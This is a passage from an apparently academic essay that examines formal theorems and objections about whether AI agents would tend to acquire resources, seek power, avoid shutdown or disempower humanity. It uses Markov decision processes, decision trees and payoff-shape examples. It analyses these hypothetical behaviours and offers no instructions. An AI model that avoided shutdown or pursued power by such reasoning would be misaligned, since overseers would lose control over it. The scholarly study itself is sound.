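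If greater capability only makes resources easier to get, a more capable AI system will never acquire fewer of them. But capability can also mean getting more out of each unit, and then the system may acquire fewer. Suppose a task needs ten units of computing and a better algorithm halves the requirement. The system then acquires five units instead of ten. Increasing differences fail here because the better algorithm makes the sixth to tenth units worthless.

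Comparing agents with different goals is harder still. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, show that weaker conditions are enough when comparing only two cases, such as two decision-makers with related objectives. An agent that gains at least as much as another from every possible increase in resources will never choose less than the other at the same price. Many pairs of goals can't be ranked this way. For example, the agent in the last column of the table buys about twice as much as the agent in the third column at a price of 3, but less at a price of 0.5.

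## Theorems about what most possible goals would favour

Monotone comparative statics can't rank many pairs of goals, which makes it a poor guide to an agent whose goal is unknown. Another group of theorems doesn't require knowing the goal. They concern which option most of the agent's possible goals would favour.

These theorems rest on the view that convergence depends on an agent's options, not on the curvature of its payoffs, so corner solutions and thresholds matter little. An agent with more money, energy or computing power can bring about more outcomes. As in Omohundro's argument that more never hurts, this can't leave the agent worse off, whatever the shape of its payoffs, and for many goals it leaves the agent better off.

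### Power in a small graph

The best-known theorems of this kind use Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward). *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a model with a finite set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent collects each time it is there. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so an agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is patient. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the largest discounted total. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be that total for an agent that starts in state $s$ and has the reward function $R$.

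Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by averaging over reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't influence. The fraction in front turns the discounted total into an average reward per step.

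In their example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Shutdown is a single state that it never leaves. Each room has an entrance and two inner states, upper and lower, and the agent can't leave a room once it has entered. In the right-hand room, it can stay in either inner state indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower state, but if it moves to the upper state, it has to leave that state at the next step. Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

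| State | Power | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | The average of one random reward |
| Left room, lower state | 0.61 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.9$ | The agent can collect the upper reward only every other step |
| Right room, lower state | 0.67 | The average of the higher of two random rewards |

These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If the only possible reward function rewarded nothing but shutdown, shutdown would have the most power.

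Turner and colleagues get round this by permuting rewards, which means giving the same numbers to different states. For example, a reward function that gives 1 to both inner states on the left and 0 to everything else favours going left. Exchanging the rewards of the two rooms, state for state, produces a function that favours going right. This works for every reward function that favours left, because the agent can do anything in the right-hand room that it could do in the left-hand one.

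The reverse doesn't always hold. Suppose the upper state is worth 1 on the right and 0.9 on the left, and every other state is worth 0. A patient agent goes right before and after the exchange, because on the left it could collect the upper reward only half the time. So among the permutations of any reward function, at least as many favour right as favour left, which Turner and colleagues compare to a vote.

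The argument makes no use of diminishing returns. The rewards could be all or nothing, and the right-hand room still couldn't lose.

The theorems cover more cases when an agent is so patient that only its long-run average reward matters. That average depends only on the cycle of states the agent ends up in, and most permutations of a reward function lead the agent towards larger collections of cycles. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leaves the player in a single "game over" state, while thousands of other states remain reachable if the player avoids it. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score. The same reasoning applies to a robot whose designers can switch it off.

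Turner and colleagues prove results about options and shutdown, but they only conjecture, by extrapolation, that the optimal policies of patient agents tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents.

Their appendix contains a warning about the extrapolation. In one small environment, an agent can move to a state with power 3/4, which gives access to three end states, or to one with power 2/3, which gives access to only two of those three. Yet with random rewards, moving to the more powerful state is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour unless the third end state is the best. Stopping to collect resources can be a detour in the same way.

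### Agents that don't choose the best option

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument doesn't require optimal policies, which no real system finds for every goal. In the paper's simplified Pac-Man, the game can end with death, a cherry or an apple. If these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible orders. An agent that maximises its payoff dies in the two where death is worth 10 and survives in the other four.

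The argument requires retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if swapping the values of outcomes can redirect its choice, for example from death to a fruit. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this is true of any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. That includes agents that choose better outcomes with higher probability but not always, agents that choose at random from the top tenth, and even agents that always choose the worst. They also prove a conjecture from the earlier paper about the size of the effect. If one set of options contains $n$ copies of another, then at least $n$ times as many permutations favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In the Pac-Man example, $n$ is 2.

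A drawback of this generality is that it also covers agents for which survival isn't useful. An agent that ignores utility and picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times out of three, because two of the outcomes happen to require survival.

The same problem affects the result for satisficers, which choose at random among outcomes that are good enough. They matter here because they resemble agents with satiable goals. Suppose Pac-Man accepts any outcome worth at least 3. In the two orders where death is worth 0, he always eats a fruit. In the other four, death and one fruit are acceptable, and he is equally likely to choose either. So only a third of the orders favour survival, though none favours death.

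The agent with ten batteries in the last section could finish with anywhere from zero to a thousand spares, all equally good outcomes. A satisficer that picks among them at random collects at least one spare with probability 1,000/1,001, while one that breaks ties by saving effort collects none. The prediction therefore depends on how the agent breaks ties and on counting each number of batteries as a separate outcome.

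The count also depends on which values we permute. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with five possible opening actions, and suppose that all except climbing down are fatal. Permuting the values of the actions favours a fatal action, because four of the five are fatal. Permuting the values of the final screens instead favours climbing down, because a living player can reach far more screens. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that we can redirect towards different outcomes more useful and more worrying than those we can redirect only towards different actions. That seems right, but it is a claim about what kinds of goals AI systems will have, which the theorem doesn't establish.

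They speculate that the tendency should grow stronger as training methods improve, if better methods are generally more retargetable. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room of the game, so no choice of rewards could direct it to another. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores well enough for the rewards to affect where it goes.

### Decision trees and random goals

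Tarsney looks for a version that assumes less about the agent's goals and environment. His setting is a finite decision tree. The agent chooses at some branching points, chance decides at others, and every path ends in one of at least three outcomes. A strategy for the whole tree produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Each position in the tree therefore has a set of lotteries that the agent can still obtain from there. The agent gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and picks the strategy with the highest expected utility.

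To represent ignorance about the agent's goal, Tarsney supposes that its utility function is "randomly generated". The distribution it comes from has to meet three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so exchanging the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely utility function.
- It is regular, so no region of possible utility functions has a probability of zero (unless the region has no volume).
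- It gives a probability of zero to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

The utilities of different outcomes needn't be independent, and the conditions don't mention curvature. A "random agent" is an agent of this kind that chooses at random between equally good options. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher of two positions as the lower, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher with probability 1. Each definition has to hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

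In the simplest ranking, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. By Proposition 1, power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. An agent with the larger set can always choose what it would have chosen from the smaller set. For any extra lottery, some utility functions also rank it above everything in the smaller set, and regularity gives those functions a positive probability, which makes the convergence strict.

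The tendency to favour power may be weak. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and an agent can choose between a position where it can bring about any of nine and one where it can bring about any of the ten. If no two outcomes tie for best, only the one agent in ten whose favourite is the extra outcome strictly prefers the larger set. The rest are indifferent and split evenly. A random agent therefore chooses more power with a probability of 55%, but only 10% of agents would give up anything to get it.

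### A set inside another set

Tarsney gets a much stronger result by requiring the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose there are three outcomes. A poor agent can raise the probability of any one of them to 0.5, leaving 0.25 for each of the others. A rich agent can raise it to 0.8, leaving 0.1 for each. Both agents can also mix these options. If we draw all possible lotteries as a triangle, with each corner representing certainty of one outcome, the poor agent's lotteries form a small triangle in the middle. This lies in the interior of the rich agent's larger triangle, so their edges don't touch.

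By Proposition 2, power in this sense of interiority is absolutely convergent. The larger set contains the best lottery in the smaller set and every lottery close enough to it. The agent can therefore shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one and get an available lottery that it prefers to everything in the smaller set. The only exception is an agent with no preferences at all.

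Here "interior" describes where one set of lotteries lies relative to another, not an amount of resources, so it is unrelated to interior solutions. Expected utility rises at a constant rate as probability moves from a worse outcome to a better one, so the rich agent chooses a point on the edge of its triangle and gives its favourite outcome the full 0.8.

Proposition 2 shows which position an agent prefers, but not how much risk it would accept to get there. Suppose the poor agent can try to become rich, but fails with probability $p$ and gets its worst outcome. If one outcome is worth 1 to it and the other two are worth 0, success raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8, so it tries whenever $p$ is below 3/8. If two outcomes are worth 1, success raises its expected utility only from 0.75 to 0.9, so it tries only when $p$ is below 1/6. Every agent with preferences would accept some risk,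 but the amount depends on its payoffs.

Tarsney uses these two propositions to support more familiar claims about convergence. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could usually have had that same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, so survival gives it more power. Free information also gives an agent more power, or at least no less, because the agent can ignore it. All-purpose resources such as money and energy fit Proposition 2 if they make an agent better at bringing about whatever it might want. He admits that this involves a good deal of idealisation. Most real choices also close off some options while opening others, and neither proposition applies to those choices.

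Permutations help with some of these cases. Tarsney counts one position as more powerful than another if relabelling the outcomes would put the set of lotteries available from the second inside the set available from the first. This ranking is only weakly convergent (Proposition 3). Suppose going up gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels A and B turns the lottery from going up into one of the two from going down, so going down gives more power. But agents that prefer A to B go up, agents that prefer B to A go down, and both preferences are equally likely. The additional lottery helps only agents that would have gone down anyway. The ranking is strictly convergent if the relabelled set lies in the interior of the other (Proposition 4).

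### Avoiding the worst or getting the best

Proposition 5 shows a limit of this approach. Tarsney uses a choice between two kinds of power to prove that there is no way to rank every pair of positions so that a random agent always tends towards the higher one.

Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. In the second, it can boost any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving the other nine with 1/12 each. An agent that is pleased by all but one outcome prefers the first position, because eliminating the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while boosting a good one gives it 11/12. An agent that is pleased by only one outcome prefers the second position, because boosting that outcome gives it 1/4, while eliminating a bad one gives it 1/9.

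The same calculation works for agents between these extremes. If $k$ outcomes are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, eliminating gives $k/9$ and boosting gives $(k+2)/12$.

| Outcomes that please the agent | Eliminate one | Boost one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.92 |

Permuting the utilities changes which outcomes please the agent but not how many, so every permutation of the agent in the first row favours boosting, and every permutation of the agent in the last row favours eliminating. To predict which power a random agent will choose, we need to know how common each type of agent is, and symmetry doesn't determine that.

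The kind of power an agent wants therefore depends on the shape of its payoffs. An agent whose goal is easy to meet in full is content with most outcomes, so it mainly wants protection against the few bad ones. If the goal instead yields no payoff below a high threshold, the agent is content with very few outcomes and wants a better chance of reaching those. Both agents seek power, but the first might use its resources for defence, while the second might use them to try for its threshold even when success is unlikely.

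### Almost complete control

Tarsney argues that this limit matters much less for an agent that could get absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With absolute power, the agent could choose any lottery, so its set of available lotteries would contain every other set. Whether it prefers to eliminate or to boost would no longer matter, since it could do both. Real agents can't have absolute power, but expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

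He allows that an agent may turn the opportunity down if its prospects without power are already very good, or if seeking power has very large downsides. The example with ten outcomes shows how much these exceptions can cover. Suppose an agent can either boost one outcome or bid for absolute power, and a failed bid leaves it with an outcome worth 0. The agent pleased by one outcome bids if its chance of success is above 1/4, while the agent pleased by nine needs a chance above 11/12. If the second agent could instead eliminate the one outcome that doesn't please it, its expected utility would already be 1, and no bid could improve on that.

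How attractive it is to seek power also depends on an agent's circumstances. Tarsney contrasts a world in which an AI system has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power with one like the present, where even the most powerful people can't hope for it and trying to get it is risky. He thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively uninformative about what AI agents will do in the second kind of world. For him, the most interesting thing to calculate is the probability that an agent would seek power when its chance of success is limited and the consequences of failure are severe. He leaves this open because the calculation requires a definite distribution of goals.

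An agent can also have absolute power in this sense without owning everything. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would go along with anyone's suggestion. Each of them can bring about any outcome without taking anything from the others. Power becomes at least partly a matter of rivalry when agents want different things and won't defer. An agent's attraction to near-absolute power therefore doesn't by itself show that it will take all the resources within reach, although among rivals who won't defer, seeking that power may be much the same as seeking all those resources.

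### Thorstad's objections to the counting argument

Thorstad makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorems. One is that they support the wrong premise. An agent's tendency to avoid shutdown helps to explain why people couldn't stop it once it was trying to disempower humanity, but not why it would try. Power as the theorems define it is also compatible with any goal. For example, an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in this sense when it tries to get into a good position to save them.

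The natural reply is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and that people could use resources to close those options off. Thorstad answers, drawing on Gallow, that disempowering people might also close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. His point about degree applies here too, since an agent can value its options without putting them above everything else. Tarsney's argument about near-absolute power is a better reply, because it directly addresses how much power an agent would want. But its two exceptions still apply, and a strong concern for human welfare could give an agent a very strong reason not to seek power.

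Thorstad's next objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad argues that if this prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make AI agents safe, and if it is wrong because a sophisticated agent would value all of Dreamland's states alike, then counting states is not a good way to predict behaviour.

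The second horn is more plausible, and Turner and Tadepalli's work can be used to answer it. In part of their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the reward depends only on the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds, and they permute the values of these four items instead of the values of individual screens. An agent that stays in the first room must value a key above a sword, so swapping those two values sends it out to fetch the sword. Dreamland would not change this count, however many states it had, because it contains no swords.

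The reply saves the argument but weakens its conclusion. The ratio in favour of leaving the room is enormous when the permutations run over screens, but when they run over items, the result is only that at least as many permutations favour leaving as staying. The argument also needs a claim about which features of the world an AI system's goals will refer to, and a theorem about permutations can't establish that claim.

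The last objection is the most serious. An agent acts on the values it has, so we can't predict what it will do by counting the permutations that would have led it to act differently. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had the swapped values. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, three-quarters of the permutations favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

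Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They point out that some permutations may be much more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The closest thing to a full reply is a theorem about trained agents in Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume the agent learned one of them. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it can choose whether to be shut down in a new situation.

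This is an improvement, because it rules out goals that training would have eliminated. For example, it excludes a goal that favours robbing old ladies if old ladies appeared in training. But the remaining goals still have to be weighted, and the training rewards can't provide the weights, because all of the remaining goals fit those rewards. If the way a system learns makes some of these goals far more likely than others, counting them can mislead in either direction.

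In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs agents that avoid shutdown even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A general tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't establish that they would, because such a catastrophe would set back many of the goals an agent might have. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

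### From options back to resources

Comparisons between sets of options hold for any payoff shape. A set that contains another is never worse, and a set that surrounds another is better for every agent that isn't indifferent to everything. Neither result needs symmetry. The permutation theorems also allow any payoffs, but they support predictions only when the permutations are about equally likely. In the simplified Pac-Man, if training made death the favourite outcome nine times out of ten, the agent would usually die, even though four of the six preference orders would still favour survival. The kind of power an agent wants, and what it would risk for it, depend on both its payoffs and the distribution of goals.

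The theorems compare sets of options, not amounts of resources, so applying them to resource acquisition requires the further assumption that more resources give an agent more options. That assumption can fail when resources are useful only in lumps. For example, a sixth battery adds no options for an agent whose machine needs ten. Lumpiness, which seemed not to matter, therefore does matter when resources are converted into options.

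Satiable goals reappear in a similar way. Once an agent has ten sound batteries, it can guarantee that the machine runs. A guaranteed outcome is a corner of the triangle of lotteries, and a corner can't lie in the interior of any set, so Proposition 2 no longer applies. An eleventh battery gives the agent at most an extra option it has no use for.

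## The objection that gathering resources can cost more than it returns

An agent that would benefit from more resources may still have no good reason to acquire them. Gallow says that a billion dollars might help him pursue his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take, and he might fail. He also describes an AI system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or develop better technology would delay the delivery.

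Talk of incentives can hide this difference, since an AI system that "will be incentivised" to gather resources may only stand to benefit from having them. Gallow adds that a free birthday candle, like a free ability, is never a disadvantage, yet nobody expects AI systems to collect birthday candles.

### Abstention as a corner solution

An agent with a concave net payoff should gather no resources exactly when the marginal return at zero is no higher than the marginal cost. The milk example fits this condition. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes, and the system can first spend $x$ minutes getting a faster vehicle, which shortens the trip by $20(1 - e^{-x/40})$ minutes. The first minute of preparation saves about half a minute of travel, and later minutes save less, so the system should leave at once. If it has ten such trips, the savings are ten times as large, and the first minute saves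 about five. The system should then prepare for 64 minutes, which saves 160 minutes of travel.

The payoff is concave in both cases, so all that abstention needs here is a goal too small to repay the preparation.

Without concavity, the condition isn't enough, as the example of the agent with the payoff $x^2$ showed. One has to check that no amount of resources, however large, returns more than it costs.

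### What random desires predict

The examples show that abstention can be rational, but not how often. Gallow approaches that question by supposing that we know nothing about what an agent wants. He takes a finite set of worlds, each a complete way that things could turn out, and represents the agent's desires by giving each world a number. An act makes some worlds more probable than others, and the agent picks the act with the highest expected value. He calls the desires "sampled randomly" if they meet three conditions:

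- Every world has the same expected value.
- A world is as likely to be better than that average by any given amount as to be worse by the same amount.
- Learning how much the agent likes one world reveals nothing about how much it likes any other.

The worlds also include the agent's own actions, so an agent that wants digits of pi may dislike pausing its calculations to gather resources. In this model, a drawback is just something about a world that the agent doesn't want.

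By Proposition 3, an agent with randomly sampled desires is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. Every set of desires has a mirror image, in which a world three points above average is instead three points below. The mirror image is just as likely as the original, and it reverses the ranking of every pair of acts. So in a one-off choice between an act that gathers resources and one that doesn't, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other.

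The model draws benefits and costs from the same random distribution, so the benefits of acquisition are as likely to exceed its costs as to fall short of them. It therefore doesn't show that acquisition usually costs more than it returns. Tarsney's random agents could favour power because they cared only about final outcomes, which they might reach by several routes. Each of Gallow's worlds includes the route, so his agents can also care about how they reach an outcome.

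With three or more acts, the odds need not be even. Gallow now assumes that the values of the worlds follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve). Let $P_A(W)$ be the probability of world $W$ if the agent chooses act $A$. The expected value of the act then varies from agent to agent in proportion to

$$\|P_A\| = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

This quantity is 1 if the act leads to one world for certain, and it shrinks as the act spreads probability over more worlds. The average value of many worlds tends to be middling, because good and bad worlds cancel out. An act with a certain outcome is therefore more often the best available, and also more often the worst. Proposition 4 thus predicts a bias towards acts that leave less to chance.

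The bias toward acts that leave less to chance is mild. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. These figures result if, for example, the first act has one certain outcome, the second has two equally likely outcomes and the third has four. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. He suspects cognitive enhancement leaves more, since an agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is smarter.

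By Proposition 5, an agent choosing among $n$ acts chooses each with a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. This minimum applies to abstention and to every other act. If one of three acts is to seize all the resources within reach, the agent in the model chooses it with a probability of at least 25%, which is not reassuring. However, the minimum depends on how one counts acts, and with ten acts it is only about 0.2%.

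### Keeping choices open

Resources are mostly useful for later decisions, so a model of one-off choices omits much of the reason to acquire them. Gallow extends the model to contingency plans, which specify what the agent will do in every situation it might face. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it would choose later and takes that into account now.

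In Gallow's game *Take or Wait?*, an agent can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are ten prizes and an agent that keeps waiting has to take the last one. Only one of the ten plans takes the first prize, so a resolute agent with random desires is 90% likely to wait on the first day. A sophisticated agent compares the first prize with its favourite among the other nine, and is also 90% likely to wait. Gallow concludes that random desires produce a bias towards acts that allow more choices later.

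By similar reasoning, the agent has some tendency to keep its present desires, because changing them can rule out options it would now prefer. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its desires.

A bias towards later choices does not always favour gaining resources. In *Take or Wait?*, the agent keeps its choices open by leaving the prize where it is, so if the prizes were sums of money, the bias would favour turning money down.

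Gallow's own counterexample is a version of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan is to take the safe option immediately, and all the others involve playing at least once, so a resolute agent will probably play. The bias favours acts that might lead to more choices, even if they might also lead to none. It could equally lead an agent to stake its savings on a venture that would require many further decisions.

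These games separate choices from resources by design. Money often does buy choices, and Gallow accepts that the two may coincide in particular decisions, but he argues that one can't infer a drive for resources from the bias alone.

### Too few, enough and too many

Thorstad calls the two halves of Bostrom's claim Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and he calls the stronger claim needed for catastrophe Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. We can express his point about degree by defining $x_c$ as the smallest amount of resources whose acquisition would permanently disempower humanity. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is then the claim that the best amount for many agents to acquire is at least $x_c$.

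The sign of the net marginal return at zero can't settle this. The agent with the payoff $10\ln(1+x)$ and a cost of 2 per unit has a marginal return of 10 at zero, so Goal Pursuit is true of it, but it stops at 4 units. If $x_c$ is 6, this agent is harmless. For a concave problem, the right check is the marginal return at $x_c$, which here is 1.43, below the cost of 2. That check can fail for a nonconvex problem. If $x_c$ is 1, the agent with the payoff $x^2$ and a cost of 3 per unit has a marginal return of only 2 there, but it still takes everything.

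Thorstad also points out that agents have several goals and may count harm to people as a loss. He describes two ways an agent might still disempower humanity. It might give human disempowerment far too little weight, or it might value success at its other goals so highly that this outweighs the harm. He calls the second rapid swamping, and how rapid it is depends on the shape of the payoff. Suppose resources are free, but an agent counts taking more than 9 units as a loss of 50. With the squared payoff, it will take more than 9 if 12 units are available, while with the logarithmic payoff, nearly 1,500 must be available. Steeply diminishing returns make swamping much slower, but they don't prevent it if enough resources are within reach.

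To support the claim that AI systems would recognise such drawbacks, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that a model can identify the drawback, but much weaker evidence of how heavily an agent would weigh it when acting on its own.

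Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that if promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, an action can only promote a goal relative to some alternative action. The claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete until we name the alternative.

If the alternative is acquiring nothing, the claim is plausible but not very worrying, because agents will rarely have only those two options. The claim would be worrying if the alternative were a moderate amount, but for many goals that version is false. A person who wants a stick of gum from the corner store is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class would do worse with extreme wealth.

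The same pattern appears without such modest goals. For the logarithmic agent with a cost of 2, taking all 9 units is worth 5.03, which is more than taking nothing (0) but less than taking 4 units (8.09).

Sharadin suggests that we could keep agents out of the dangerous choice by making moderate resources easy to get, for example through a basic income. This would work for the logarithmic agent, which would buy no more if given four free units. With increasing returns, free resources could instead lead an agent to buy more. At a price of 10 per unit, an agent with the payoff $x^2$ buys nothing, because all nine units would cost 90 and yield only 81. If it gets the first four free, the other five cost 50 and raise its payoff by 65, so it buys them all.

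The obvious counterexample to Sharadin is an open-ended goal such as calculating digits of pi, for which more resources always seem to help. He replies, much like Gallow, that extreme amounts of resources are harder to pursue, and that failing to get them can leave the agent worse off than failing to get a moderate amount. How much this matters again depends on the payoff. Suppose an agent can either take 10 units for certain or gamble on getting 1,000 units or nothing. If its payoff is proportional to its resources, it should gamble whenever the chance of success is above 1%. With the logarithmic payoff, the chance must be above about 35%.

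Sharadin also considers a rival account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. On this account, extra money does not by itself bring an agent that wants to count grains of sand closer to a complete count. But the account leaves out what the agent could do with the money later, which is its only reason to want the money. Sharadin notes that the account could include the chance of later success, but says this brings back the need to compare alternatives.

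### Whether capability lowers the cost

One reply is that all these examples describe agents who find resources hard to get. A superintelligent system might make a billion dollars in an afternoon. Bostrom's argument from self-replicating probes has the same form, since one probe takes few resources to build and eventually brings in vastly more.

Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says costs will be low is assuming something about the agent's desires. If intelligence and goals vary independently, we aren't entitled to that assumption.

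This is right about things an agent dislikes for their own sake. Someone who dislikes robbing banks doesn't dislike it less after getting better at it. But gathering resources often uses up time, energy or other means that the agent would otherwise use for its goal. Whatever that goal is, the agent has more of these means left if it uses less of them to gather resources. A more capable agent needs less of them to gather the same amount, and this never reduces the amount that is best for it to gather.

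In the milk example, a system that can prepare ten times as fast should spend 6.4 minutes getting a better vehicle instead of leaving at once, because this saves 16 minutes on the trip. But greater capability can also reduce the need for resources, as a better algorithm does. If the system can also drive ten times as fast, the trip takes only 3 minutes, and preparation can save at most 2 of them. The first minute of preparation again saves only half a minute, so the system should go straight to the store.

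The reply works only if greater capability reduces the effort of acquiring resources faster than it reduces the need for them. This is probably true for a goal that could use a galaxy's worth of resources, but it may not be for a small task.

### Plans that begin with acquisition

Another reply challenges what Gallow infers from Proposition 3. In June 2023 he posted *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]* online for comments, and Jeremy Gillen objected that the basic model didn't let an agent improve its position for later. Gillen proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, which an agent can edit over a million time steps. The agent can change a number slightly at each step, or it can first improve its technology and then make larger changes. Gillen thought most randomly chosen goals would favour improving the technology early.

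Gallow replied that two biases pull in opposite directions. More plans include early acquisition, which favours it, but those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He said he had no idea which bias was stronger. Gillen then considered a case with neither bias, in which the world is fully predictable and the number of available actions is the same with or without better technology. He argued that even if any two complete plans were equally likely to be preferred, almost all the *best* plans could still begin with better technology.

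A small example supports his point. An agent starts at zero on a number line and has ten steps. At each step it can stay where it is or move one unit left or right. It can instead spend the first step on an upgrade that makes every later move cover ten units. For each whole number from −100 to 100, one possible agent wants to finish as close to it as possible and another wants to finish as far from it as possible. Any two finishing points are therefore equally likely to be preferred, as in Proposition 3. Of the 402 possible agents, 371 (92%) do better with the upgrade, 18 do worse, and 13 do equally well.

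Gallow's assumptions give a very different answer for the same number line. He treats each complete history as a separate world with an independent value, even if two histories end at the same point. Each of the four possible first steps begins the same number of histories, so the chance that the best history starts with the upgrade is 25%.

The result therefore depends mostly on whether similar outcomes have similar values. Other commenters on the draft objected to the independence condition for this reason, and they seem right, because an agent that wants paperclips will usually value two worlds with the same number of paperclips about equally. Proposition 3 doesn't need independence as long as reflected desires remain equally likely, but Gallow's proofs of Propositions 4 and 5 do use it. One commenter also called any distribution over possible goals arbitrary, except the one that training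 produces. That criticism applies equally to the 92% and 25% figures.

Even for these 402 agents, the result depends on how many steps the upgrade takes. If it takes eight of the ten, the upgrade is still better for 92% of them. If it takes nine, the agent has time for only one long move, which takes it no farther than ten short ones would. The upgrade is then better for none of them, so none has a reason to acquire it, and the 18 still do worse with it. We can't infer how many steps an upgrade takes from the agents' rationality or the number of goals they have.

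## Goals that can be fully met

An agent that needs ten batteries to run its machine has no use for a thousand. One proposed answer to the convergence argument is to build AI systems whose goals are all limited in this way. On this view, the danger comes from open-ended goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A system with a limited goal would take what the goal requires and leave the rest to others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant part of this, since resources in their model have positive value only if the best strategy requires them.

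The answer works for some limited goals and fails for others, partly because "limited" can mean several different things.

### Reaching a ceiling, approaching one, and having none

Some payoffs have a ceiling that the agent can reach. If $x$ is the amount of resources the agent holds, $\min(x/10, 1)$ reaches its maximum of 1 at ten units. The payoff $1 - e^{-x}$ approaches 1 but never reaches it, and $\ln(1+x)$ has diminishing returns but no ceiling.

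The table gives the best amount for each payoff as the price falls. It includes $x/(1+x)$, which also has a ceiling of 1 but approaches it more slowly.

| Payoff | Ceiling | Price 0.001 | Price 0.000001 | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x/10, 1)$ | Reached | 10 | 10 | 10 or any larger amount |
| $1 - e^{-x}$ | Approached quickly | 6.9 | 13.8 | Everything |
| $x/(1+x)$ | Approached slowly | 30.6 | 999 | Everything |
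| $\ln(1+x)$ | None | 999 | 999,999 | Everything |

Only the satiable goal limits acquisition regardless of price. If resources are free, an agent whose payoff approaches a ceiling without reaching it takes everything, just like an agent whose payoff has no ceiling. But if resources have any price, the payoff $1 - e^{-x}$ is nearly as safe as a satiable goal, since making them a thousand times cheaper raises the optimal amount by only 6.9 units. The same price cut multiplies the logarithmic agent's optimal amount by a thousand.

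### A million paperclips

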